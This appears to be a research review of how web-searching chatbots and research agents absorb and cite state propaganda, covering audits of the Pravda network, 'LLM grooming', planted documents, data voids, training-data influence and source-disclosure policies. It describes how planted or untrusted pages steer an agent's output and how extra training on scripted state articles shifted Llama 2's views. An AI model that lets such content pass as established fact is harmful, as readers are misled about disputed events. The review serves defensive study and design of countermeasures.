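- Comparing an attacked report with a clean one didn't expose the attack either. The two were more alike than clean reports on different questions about the same topic, since the attack changed only a sentence or two.

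Training can make models less sensitive to repetition. Schuster and colleagues retrained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice. This training and a prompt to consider credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences among sources. They tested the method on invented facts in tables, and it may work less well when web pages repeat a claim in different words.

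The most promising result concerns how one part of an agent passes information to another. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly judged the origins of 97 of 100 weak claims in *LaunderBench*. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own judgement as a label reduced that number to 3. The summaries had left out the warning about the claim's origin, just as an agent's notes can leave out why it opened the state outlet's page. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) describes a related idea, semantic laundering, in which a poorly supported claim becomes acceptable once it passes through a trusted part of an agent system.

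Jiao and colleagues propose that one model judge the sources and a second write the answer from a briefing and this judgement instead of the pages. When the judgement was correct, four OpenAI models that had often been fooled presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. The first model still has to judge the sources correctly, because the second would pass on a wrong judgement just as effectively. Supplying only a map of which pages cited which helped much less, and the most easily fooled model still accepted 22 of 30 weak claims.

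### A template opened just before writing

An agent may not need a layout until it is ready to write. It could spend half an hour reading reliable sources about the country, then open the state outlet's page to see how a brief should look. It would then read the outlet's paragraph on the border dispute at the stage where planted documents had the most influence, with little or no research left to correct it.

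This is an inference from the timing experiment, and the effect of a template could be much smaller. The planted documents directly answered the agent's research question and arrived as search results that it was supposed to use as evidence. A page opened for its headings serves a different purpose, and the model may treat it differently. In the experiment with labels, GPT-5.5 was far less likely to adopt a false claim marked as an example than one marked as a reference. But a model that imitates a page's style may also copy more of its content than one that only consults the page. Nobody has tested which of these effects is stronger when a template arrives late.

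The precautions are easy enough to take without waiting for that experiment. The agent could choose its template before it starts the research, so that later sources might contradict anything it picked up from the template. Better still, a separate step could open the page and pass on only the headings and the approximate length of each section, so that the border paragraph would never reach the model that writes the brief.

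That step would still need to replace loaded headings such as "Reunification with the east" with plain descriptions, so the layout would lose some of its style. A developer could also supply a few neutral templates and avoid the search, but users with unusual requests would then get a less suitable format.

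## Propaganda outlets in chatbot answers

Chatbots that search the web can find real propaganda without any help from researchers. Much of the evidence concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that only republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin commentators and Russian officials. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes the network, which began in April 2022 and targets 49 countries in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, found that an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs it.

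The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them. One of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with about 14.4 million for RT's website.

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably meant to influence AI models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). The network's articles could enter the data that companies use to train models, or appear in the search results that a chatbot reads before it answers. John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His statement shows that he had this aim, but not that the network's operators share it or that the tactic works.

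The network was still active in February 2026, when more than twenty of its websites carried an unsupported story about a phone call between the Ukrainian president and the Belgian prime minister, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

### How often propaganda appears

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It prompted them about each claim in three ways: an innocent question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request intended to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers, rejected them in 48%, and neither repeated nor rejected them in the rest.

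Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim.

In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, counted the sources cited in chatbot answers rather than false claims. The questions put to the chatbots covered five topics related to the war in Ukraine, and 18% of the answers cited Russian state media or other sources tied to the Russian state.

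Researchers published several more audits in 2026. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reports that the British think tank Demos based its audit on 50 narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late head of Russia's Wagner mercenaries. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used false narratives from Russia, China and Iran that NewsGuard had identified. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covered claims that mainstream news had ignored. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) describes the largest audit, which covered nearly 90,000 answers.

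| Audit | Questions | Systems | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 45, on 15 false claims | 10 chatbots | Answers that repeated a false claim, even with a caution | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13, in English | 4 chatbots | Answers that confirmed a false claim | 5% |
| | | | Answers that linked to the Pravda network | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15, in each of five languages | 4 chatbots | Answers that cited Russian state-attributed sources | 18% |
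| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien | On 50 narratives, in three languages | 5 models | Answers that endorsed a narrative, repeated it uncritically or treated it as legitimate debate | 16.6% |
| NPR | 30, in English | 6 chatbots | Answers that did not fully debunk a false narrative | About 25% |
| GDI | On topics without mainstream coverage | 2 models | Answers that repeated a contested claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |
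| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, drawn from propaganda and from news | 5 models | Answers that aligned with Kremlin narratives | Under 10% |

### Why the results differ

The results of GDI's audit depend heavily on the counting rule, as one answer shows. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude Sonnet 5 replied that, according to Russia's defence ministry, Russian units had "liberated" it. The model added that all the reports it found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation.

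By GDI's definitions, this answer repeats the claim but flags it. NewsGuard would probably have classed it as misinformation, because it counts answers that repeat a false claim "only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues would probably not have counted it as support, since it didn't confirm the claim. *Talking points* would count it as citing state media, regardless of what it said about them.

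GDI's headline figure of about 70% therefore includes some answers that repeated a claim without presenting it as true. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers on contested claims. For Mistral Large, the other model, the figures were 48% and about 34%.

NewsGuard's audit and the one by Alyukov and colleagues differ much less in how often chatbots linked to the Pravda network than in how often they repeated false claims. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of the 450 answers (12%) linked to Pravda articles. Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's questions, and 14 of the 160 answers to these (9%) linked to the network. The comparison is rough, because the two audits covered different chatbots and nearly all of the links in the second came from Microsoft's Copilot. Still, much of the gap in false-claim rates (33.6% versus 5%)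 probably comes from what each team counted as repeating a claim.

The results also depend on the choice of questions. In the ISD audit, 11% of answers to neutral questions cited state-attributed sources, compared with 18% for biased questions and 24% for "malicious" ones. Many of the malicious questions asked for one-sided evidence, such as a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians, so it isn't surprising that the answers cited outlets that publish such accusations. The researchers also used only five questions of each kind, which they translated and put to every chatbot.

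Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and not publishing all of them. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it promotes its data as a filter for AI models. But its questions do resemble a real situation, because someone who sees a false story on social media may well ask a chatbot about it in the story's own words.

Greene and Shapiro provide better evidence about ordinary use. Their software generated questions from both propaganda and news reports about Ukraine, and answers to the news-based questions aligned with Kremlin narratives even less often. Chatbots could still repeat propaganda often when asked about obscure claims. If a chatbot did so in 2% of its answers to ordinary questions and 30% of its answers about little-known false stories, a broad audit and a narrow one could find very different rates and both be accurate.

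The systems have also changed. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, reported in 2025 that the rate of false claims in NewsGuard's general monitoring had risen from 18% to 35% in a year. NewsGuard attributed the rise to chatbots having begun to search the web instead of refusing to answer. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% in January 2026. Each round covers false claims in general and uses different claims, so the rates are only a rough guide to the trend.

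A chatbot can do well on one measure and badly on another, so one that never cites a propaganda outlet may still repeat its claims. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while Copilot gave nearly all the answers with Pravda links. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude was the best at correcting Kremlin perspectives and ChatGPT rarely aligned with Kremlin positions.

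### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, topics that reliable sources have barely covered. A search on such a topic returns mostly poor sources, and the chatbot uses them. Three of their 13 questions concerned claims that major media had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers to these linked to the Pravda network. Five questions closely matched details that appeared only in Pravda stories, and 20 of the 160 answers to these linked to the network.

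They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They also doubt that the network targets data voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

But the network doesn't need to target data voids deliberately, because if it publishes millions of articles, some will be the only accounts of their subjects in a given language. Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible because falsehoods do well on obscure topics until somebody rebuts them. A publisher trying to groom chatbots may succeed where there is a data void. The results for the widely debunked claims are evidence against the stronger fear that volume alone can overwhelm good reporting.

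Other audits support the data-void explanation. The ISD audit asked about well-covered subjects and found only two links that led to the Pravda network. GDI chose its questions for their lack of mainstream coverage and found the highest rate of repetition. In a working paper that NPR describes, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

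The explanation affects the remedy. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for only one of 34 answers, down from 30. But about as many answers agreed with the claim with the list (10) as without it (13), though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Excluding an outlet does not supply the missing facts, and its claims may still appear on other websites. It would help more if someone produced reliable reporting on the topic.

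An agent writing the country brief could easily run into a data void. Foreign newspapers may never have explained how a minor border dispute began, while the state outlet has a full account in good English.

### Links in answers that reject the claim

NewsGuard's report describes a case much like the country brief. NewsGuard asked chatbots whether President Trump had ordered the closure of a US military facility in Alexandroupolis, Greece. He had not, and one chatbot correctly answered that there was no definitive evidence of such an order. But its list of sources included three Pravda articles claiming that Trump had ordered the closure. NewsGuard objects that this sends readers to an unreliable website, and that readers may trust the site because the list doesn't distinguish good sources from bad ones.

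NewsGuard writes that this happened "occasionally" and gives no count. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 of the 34 answers with Pravda links did not support the false claim. Only one of the 30 explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About two-thirds gave some other warning, for example that the claim was unverified, and about a third presented the Pravda pages as part of a set of "conflicting reports".

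Fact-checkers can have good reason to cite a false story they reject, as evidence of who made a claim. The chatbot may have listed the articles for that reason, but it may also have listed them only because its search returned them, or taken background about the facility from them. Readers can't tell from the list which of the three happened.

A reader who opens one of the articles will see a headline that the chatbot has just contradicted, which is a reason to trust the site less. But a reader who sees only an address such as NATO.news-pravda.com may trust the site more, assuming that it helped the chatbot correct the claim. None of the audits measured how readers reacted.

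The state outlet in the country brief might gain more trust than the Pravda sites do in a chatbot's rebuttal. Readers of the rebuttal at least learn that somebody has made a false claim, whereas the brief never discusses the outlet's reporting and so gives its readers no reason to doubt it.

### What the audits reveal about purpose

Most of the audits cannot show why a chatbot cited a page. In the ISD audit, ChatGPT answered requests for a list of Ukrainian war crimes by citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. Maristany de las Casas thinks that appearing beside verified sources made the article look authoritative. The audit would have counted the citation the same way if ChatGPT had cited the article as an example of Russian propaganda.

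FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, reports that major AI platforms usually cite propaganda aligned with the interests of US adversaries when they answer questions about international conflicts. It concludes that this makes the propaganda "appear authoritative". Frequent citation alone doesn't show this, because a citation can come with a warning and readers may ignore the citation.

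NewsGuard, NPR and Demos examined how the answers treated false claims, which is more informative than counting links. Demos also found that 30.9% of answers addressed the topic without revealing that the material came from a sanctioned group. These answers could lend credibility to the group's content, but not to its name. Some of the systems Demos tested were old or unusual. OpenAI replied that its model in the study had been available only to developers and had since been retired.

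Alyukov and colleagues came closest to studying what chatbots use sources for, because they described how the text around each Pravda link presented it. But that text may not reflect everything the chatbot used the page for.

GDI looked at what the models read as well as what they cited. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, and only one of them produced citations, so GDI had to identify many of its sources from the wording of the answers. Claude read more state-aligned and sanctioned websites than Mistral did, but drew its answers from fewer of them. This is direct evidence that a model can open an untrusted page without relying on it for an answer, but it doesn't show whether those pages affected the answer in other ways. If an agent used an uncited page only for its layout, neither a list of links nor a search for borrowed claims would reveal this.

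NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a false narrative than in those where it succeeded. The sources may have misled the model, but the pattern doesn't prove it, because a topic with little reliable coverage would lead to both more state-aligned sources and more mistakes.

### Reputable websites that link to the network

People also cite Pravda pages without explaining what they are. ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro-Russia Pravda network* found that about 900 websites, including major news outlets, had linked to the network's articles within a year. ISD reviewed a sample of more than 300 English-language sites, including fact-checkers and academic institutions. Just over 80% of the citations treated the article as credible, and fewer than 5% properly explained that it came from a Russia-aligned information operation.

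A research agent could therefore pick up the network's material without opening any of its pages. If a local newspaper cites a Pravda article and the agent cites the newspaper, the reader sees only the newspaper's name. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found links to the network on Wikipedia and in the notes that users of the social network X add to misleading posts. Some users cited Pravda pages in their notes to debunk pro-Kremlin narratives and others to justify them, so a simple count of links would be misleading here too.

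### Free state media and closed newspapers

State outlets rarely charge readers because governments fund them. Many newspapers have paywalls or block crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies and others. An agent may therefore be able to open a state outlet's country brief but not a newspaper's.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined a large collection of English web pages used to train models. They compared state media under government editorial control, such as RT, with editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share rose sharply after mid-2024, mainly because independent outlets opted out of crawling.

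State media of both kinds made up only 0.36% of all pages in the collection in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows that controlled outlets' share of all pages rose only slightly, from about 0.14% to about 0.18%, while the share of independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The comparison leaves out privately owned newspapers.

These figures depend on how outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings from the State Media Monitor database to every year. In 2025 the database reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America as controlled, a category that also includes Al Jazeera. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. NPR used the same database to identify state media, so its counts also depend on the database's classifications.

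The evidence on live searches is less worrying. NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at rates mostly similar to those in ordinary search results. Greene and Shapiro found that models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news sources much more often. A publisher can block the crawlers that collect training data while still letting search tools find its pages. None of these audits gave an agent the same questions with and without access to paywalled newspapers, which would directly test the effect of that access.

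To test what happens when a model has to rely on state media, Li and colleagues gave four older models state media articles and asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. The articles made the English answers agree less with Wikipedia, the study's standard of accuracy, in eight of the 16 combinations of model and sources. They made no difference in six and increased agreement in two.

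State media from only one country also tended to make the models' answers differ more between languages. The effect was greatest for articles in English, which governments often write for foreign readers. Combining articles from every country that claimed a territory made the answers more consistent across languages but no more accurate by this standard. An agent that balanced the state outlet's account of the border dispute against the account from the neighbour's state outlet could therefore still get the history wrong.

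The articles also resembled the border paragraph in their wording. One Russian outlet wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while a Ukrainian outlet wrote that Russia had "annexed" it. "Rejoined" rests on the same kind of assumption as "recovered".

### State media in training data

State media can influence a model through its training data, before the model searches for anything. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for text from Chinese state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public collection of training data. They found matches in 1.64% of its Chinese documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so blocking those websites would miss most of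 the copies.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave the open model Llama 2 extra training on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's description of China changed from an autocracy to a democratic country.

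Companies don't reveal enough about their training data for anyone to repeat this experiment on commercial models, so Waight and colleagues instead asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. People who compared the answers without knowing the original language judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. In a comparison of 37 countries, models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the media were less free. Cultural differences could explain part of this, but the researchers argue that state control of the media best explains their results overall.

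These audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models were substantially better at completing phrases from state-coordinated media, which suggests they had memorised more of these phrases. Their answers aren't necessarily more biased, since a model can memorise a slogan and still identify it as propaganda.

Waight and colleagues warn that models can "launder strategic rhetoric into seemingly objective information". This is closer to information laundering than to credibility laundering, because the reader never sees the outlet's name.

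Training data also limits what the deletion test can show. A country brief written without the state outlet's page isn't necessarily neutral, because the model may have learned to call the neighbouring government a "regime" from the same outlet's articles during training.

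## What a research tool should disclose about its sources

An auditor can rerun an agent without the state outlet's page, but someone who receives the country brief by email can't and has to rely on what the tool discloses. Listing the outlet as a source may lead that reader to think it is reliable, but omitting it hides that its page supplied the section order, the headline style and the paragraph on the border dispute.

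The dilemma exists partly because a single list of sources serves several purposes. Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, note that citations give credit, place a claim among earlier research and let readers scrutinise it. The outlet's page may deserve credit for the layout, but readers can't use it to check the brief's growth figures, and a bare link doesn't show that difference.

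### What current tools record

In its documentation, OpenAI tells developers who display web results to make the inline citations prominent and clickable. Developers get the longer list of consulted pages only if they request it, and the documentation has no instruction to show it to users.

OpenAI's log also usually contains the agent's search queries, which are the closest thing to a record of why it searched. An auditor could tell from the query "country brief template" that the agent was looking for a format, but couldn't tell its purpose from "country overview".

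Anthropic also returns search results separately from citations. Google Cloud returns the queries, a list of retrieved references, and links connecting these references to passages in the answer. A reference without a link could reveal a page the system retrieved but did not use. However, *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* found no uncredited sources in Gemini's responses in July 2026. xAI, which makes the Grok models, lets developers turn inline citations off. The response may then still list the sources the model encountered, but without connecting them to passages. Like the other companies' formats, xAI's seems to have no field for why the model opened a page.

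Perplexity's responses listed uncited pages in the spring 2025 data that Strauss and colleagues studied, but not in another study's data from July 2026. The two studies collected their data differently, so this doesn't prove that Perplexity now reveals less.

### How many visited pages go uncited

Research agents leave most of the pages they visit uncited. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) reports averages for agents built on several models. On the first attempt, the GPT-4.1 agent visited 96 pages and gave 29 citations, and the GPT-4.1-mini agent visited 111 pages and gave 20. By the third round, after feedback, the GPT-4.1-mini agent visited 36% more pages but gave only 10% more citations. Both models are old, so current agents may behave differently.

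Part of the gap comes from how the systems are designed. Strauss and colleagues compared models on identical questions and found that the models gave between 0.19 and 0.45 extra citations for each extra page they visited, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that companies could narrow the gap by changing how their systems retrieve and cite pages.

A narrower gap between the documents an agent retrieves and those it cites isn't always better, though. Wen, Dong and colleagues measured "document utilization", the number of documents an agent cites divided by the number it retrieves, in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026). When they removed details such as the period or country of interest from research questions, two agents cited a slightly larger share of what they had retrieved (1.5 and 2.1 percentage points more), although vaguer questions generally led to answers that met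 users' needs less well. An agent could also raise its score by citing the state outlet for its headings. The measure doesn't distinguish pages the agent rejected from pages that shaped the text without credit.

Strauss and colleagues recommend a standard log that gives every page a fixed identifier and tracks it from the search query to the citation. Existing monitoring software could produce such a log. It would include a relevance score for each page but not the agent's reason for opening it. A field for the reason would be easy to add, but the agent would have to fill it in accurately.

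### A system that stores the reason for each finding

*VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that comes close to recording what it used each source for. For each finding, it stores an exact quotation, a summary, the page's address, the search task that led there and the criterion the finding addresses. For the country brief, one criterion might be how the border dispute began. No language model rewrites these records afterwards, so a sentence from the state outlet should keep its attribution. An agent that compresses its notes could lose that attribution.

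VeriTrace also scores each page from 1 to 5, separately for relevance and credibility. If a search returns relevant pages with low credibility, the agent looks for confirmation in authoritative sources. The scores that trigger this step appear to be averages, so one propaganda page among several good ones might not trigger it.

When a new finding contradicts an earlier one, the agent records the contradiction and keeps the earlier evidence. So if the agent found a historian who denies the outlet's statement that the army "recovered" the province, its records could include both the statement and the denial.

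Even this system would struggle to record what happened in the country brief, because it stores findings and a section order isn't one. If the agent opened a page for its layout, the system would probably either keep no record of the page or store its background paragraph as ordinary evidence. Zhao and colleagues mainly tested whether their design improves reports. On one benchmark, it scored 1.8 percentage points higher overall than the best rival system using the same model. That result doesn't show whether the records would help a reader judge a source.

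### Five policies for the country brief

Suppose the agent opened 40 pages and took nearly all of its facts from three of them, which belong to the national statistics office, the electoral commission and an international news agency. A tool could handle the brief's sources in five ways:

| Policy | The brief's source list |
|---|---|
| Cite only evidence | Statistics office; electoral commission; news agency |
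| List every page opened | Statistics office; electoral commission; news agency; state outlet; 36 other pages |
| Add role labels | Statistics office (growth figures); electoral commission (election dates); news agency (foreign relations); state outlet (section order, headline style, paragraph on the border dispute) |
| Add reliability labels | Statistics office (government agency); electoral commission (government agency); news agency (editorially independent); state outlet (owned and directed by the government) |
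| Keep untrusted pages out of the writing step | Statistics office; electoral commission; news agency; university history of the border dispute. Layout from the news agency's own country brief |

Citing only evidence produces the shortest list, and every link in it should help the reader check a claim. The outlet gains no credibility from the list, which omits it. But the policy relies on the agent to recognise when it is using a page as evidence. In the table, the agent treated the outlet's page as a layout and didn't cite it, so the border paragraph has no source. An agent that followed the policy correctly would have to cite the outlet for that paragraph or remove the paragraph. Even then, the reader wouldn't learn that the outlet's page had also influenced the brief's wording.

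The full list is useful to auditors, and to publishers who want to know when agents read their work. It does much less for ordinary readers, who see the outlet among the sources the agent relied on. A long list may also look impressive. Some AI users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed thought "the more sources the better". For the agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, a full list would have had about 100 entries, too many for most people to check. It would still omit pages that reached the model only as search snippets.

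Role labels address unearned trust in the outlet most directly, because they show the reader why the agent chose the page. But they can be wrong. Labeling the outlet only "format" would reassure readers about a page that had supplied factual claims, which is worse than having no label. The tool should therefore check the agent's description of its own work, for instance by searching the brief for wording that resembles the page. This would probably catch the border paragraph, which the agent only lightly reworded, but would be much less likely to catch the word "regime" or the omission of the February raid.

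Reliability labels describe the source rather than how the agent used it. They are most useful for the border paragraph, since the outlet's ownership gives readers a reason to doubt its account. But a source's reliability varies with the subject. The same government owns the outlet and runs the statistics office, so a label based on ownership could make readers doubt good growth figures.

Labelling some sources can also make the others look more credible. LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, describe an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues on labels for AI-generated images. The labels reduced belief in false claims shown with AI-generated images, but they also made people more willing to believe false claims shown with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims shown with labelled images. Similarly, a research tool that labels a well-known state outlet but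 misses an obscure impostor site could make the impostor look safe.

The fifth policy prevents some of the influence that the others only disclose, because the model that writes the brief never sees the outlet's page. If the tool extracts the headings from that page instead of using the news agency's brief, it should add a line such as "Layout adapted from the state outlet's country brief". The policy takes extra work, may carry over loaded headings, and depends on the tool to identify untrusted pages.

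A tool could ask the user for a template instead of searching for one. People often leave such preferences out of their first request. Wen and colleagues collected 176 research questions that three junior researchers had later made more specific. In 33% of these, the first version left out a preference, such as the format of the answer or the criteria for a comparison. The agents they tested often went ahead without asking for missing details.

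No single policy deals with every harm, but several can be combined. The tool should keep the outlet's text away from the model that writes the brief and cite evidence beside each claim. If an untrusted source still contributes something, the tool should list the contribution and the source's owner. The other pages can go in a log that users and auditors can open.

### How readers respond to disclosures

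No experiment seems to have tested role labels in an AI report's source list. The closest evidence comes from disclosures about AI itself.

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people in Germany a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A randomly chosen group also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might have quality problems. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. Their existing attitudes towards chatbots mattered much more. Although 55% of participants failed an attention check, excluding them made little difference to the results. Greussing and colleagues suggest the disclaimer may have been too generic, which would fit the failure of general warnings about biased autocomplete.

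More detailed disclosures can have an effect, but perhaps not the intended one. LeeYouk and Karahalios summarise a study in which detailed disclosures about AI in news increased source-checking but reduced trust and subscriptions. The results in the study itself, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* by Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), are less clear-cut. Its 40 participants read short articles that ChatGPT had edited or rewritten from mainstream news. Everyone first read four articles without a disclosure. One group then read articles with a single sentence about the use of AI. The other group read articles with a paragraph describing what the AI had done, along with a statement that a human had reviewed the text and an address for reporting errors.

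| | No disclosure | One sentence | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| How often readers asked to see an article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| How often readers would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The paragraph significantly lowered trust only in lifestyle articles, and its overall effect on subscriptions was not quite significant (p = 0.059). Since the articles without a disclosure always came first, practice or tiredness could explain some of the changes. The researchers also excluded six people who had not noticed or read a disclosure, so the results describe only people who did. Readers said they asked for sources more often out of interest in the topic than out of distrust.

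A fall in trust is harmful only if the source deserved it. The chatbot's answers about sunscreen were correct, and the news articles came from mainstream outlets, so neither experiment could show whether disclosures help people distrust the right sources. A test of role labels would need both reliable and unreliable sources. If the labels lowered trust in the state outlet and left trust in the statistics office unchanged, they would have worked, even though average trust had fallen.

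Some evidence suggests that the stated purpose matters to people. According to LeeYouk and Karahalios, Li and Lu found that people responded more favourably to AI-generated news images when the stated reason for using AI was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to save money. LeeYouk and Karahalios also built a system that lets people who post AI-generated or AI-edited images say what they used AI for. In a test with 15 viewers, those who liked a disclosure did not always trust the image. A role label should likewise let readers appreciate a tool's honesty about the state outlet without trusting the outlet.

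A study by Wittenberg and colleagues, which LeeYouk and Karahalios also describe, supports using role and reliability labels together. It compared labels that explained how a post was made, which are more like role labels, with labels that warned the post could mislead, which are more like reliability labels. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that only identified AI as the origin did little to change whether people intended to engage with those posts.

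Companies may have little reason to offer either. LeeYouk and Karahalios report that in 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether or not the disclosure was mandatory. A company whose tool discloses that it borrowed from a state outlet could likewise lose customers to a competitor whose tool doesn't.

### Showing details without burying the reader

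Extra labels also take up space. Six of the 34 participants in Prajod and colleagues' study thought people would skip a detailed disclosure, and some compared it to accepting cookies without reading the notice. Yet 22 preferred a paragraph-long disclosure to a single sentence. Of the 11 who preferred the sentence, 8 suggested a short notice that readers could expand. Warren and colleagues' interviewees similarly tended to prefer drop-down panels to pop-ups, and wanted excerpts showing what the answer had taken from each source.

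Few people open expandable source notes, so anything that affects how they should read a claim belongs in the text. The border paragraph should begin with a phrase such as "According to the state outlet", which would remain if someone exported the brief as a PDF. The note about the section order can go in an expandable list, because a reader who misses it won't misunderstand any claim.

### What the law requires

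Four sets of rules are relevant to this problem, but none clearly requires a research agent to reveal why it opened a page.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form, and anyone who makes a deepfake with AI must disclose that they did. It also requires disclosure for AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties could apply to the country brief, but readers would learn only that AI wrote it, not that a state outlet influenced it. Labels can also be missing. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which four social media platforms labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin.

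The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In October 2025, Maristany de las Casas wrote that ChatGPT was close to this threshold, and it has probably passed it since. A service that the European Commission designates as very large must assess and reduce systemic risks, which could include the spread of state propaganda. But its provider could reduce that risk by blocking certain outlets, without telling users how it used the others.

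EU sanctions prohibit distributing content from RT, Sputnik and some other Russian outlets. Maristany de las Casas asked the Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply when a chatbot cites one of these outlets. The three uses in the country brief show why the question is difficult. If the state outlet were sanctioned, copying its border paragraph would look most like distributing its content, borrowing its section order would look least like it, and a link would fall somewhere in between.

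In December 2025, the White House issued guidance on the AI tools that US federal agencies buy. Leah Siskind of FDD discusses it in a CyberScoop opinion piece, *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence*. The guidance aims to ensure that these tools are "truthful" and "ideologically neutral", and it includes transparency about citation practices, so it comes closest to the problem of the source list. However, it covers only government purchases, and a tool could disclose every source it cites without explaining why it cited each one.

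### Who decides which sources are untrusted

Siskind's article also shows how contested reliability ratings can be. Siskind groups Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government funds, with Russian and Chinese state media as propaganda. He reports FDD's findings that 57% of AI answers about current international conflicts cited state-aligned propaganda, and that 70% of neutral questions about the Israel-Hamas war led to citations of Al Jazeera. Someone who regards Al Jazeera as a legitimate news organisation would probably get a much lower figure than 57%.

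The article supports the requirement that AI tools be ideologically neutral, but it also recommends that companies give state-controlled media lower priority. Critics could call that a breach of neutrality, especially if a company's list of these outlets covered rival governments more thoroughly than friendly ones.

Factual labels are easier to defend than verdicts. People with opposite views of Al Jazeera can both check the label "funded by the government of Qatar", but not the label "propaganda". Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbots either block Russian state-attributed sources or label them with their origin, ownership and background.

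Even factual labels sometimes require judgement. Maristany de las Casas distinguishes official government channels, outlets that a state openly controls, and outlets that hide their links to a state. Identifying a hidden link requires several pieces of evidence, which people can interpret differently. A label based on such a judgement should name whoever made it and give the date, because classifications change. The State Media Monitor database, for example, reclassified the agency that runs Voice of America in 2025.

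Maristany de las Casas also wants AI companies to build a shared list of state-attributed sources. This would make their labels more consistent, but a mistake in the list could affect every major chatbot. A small outlet wrongly listed would need a quick way to appeal.

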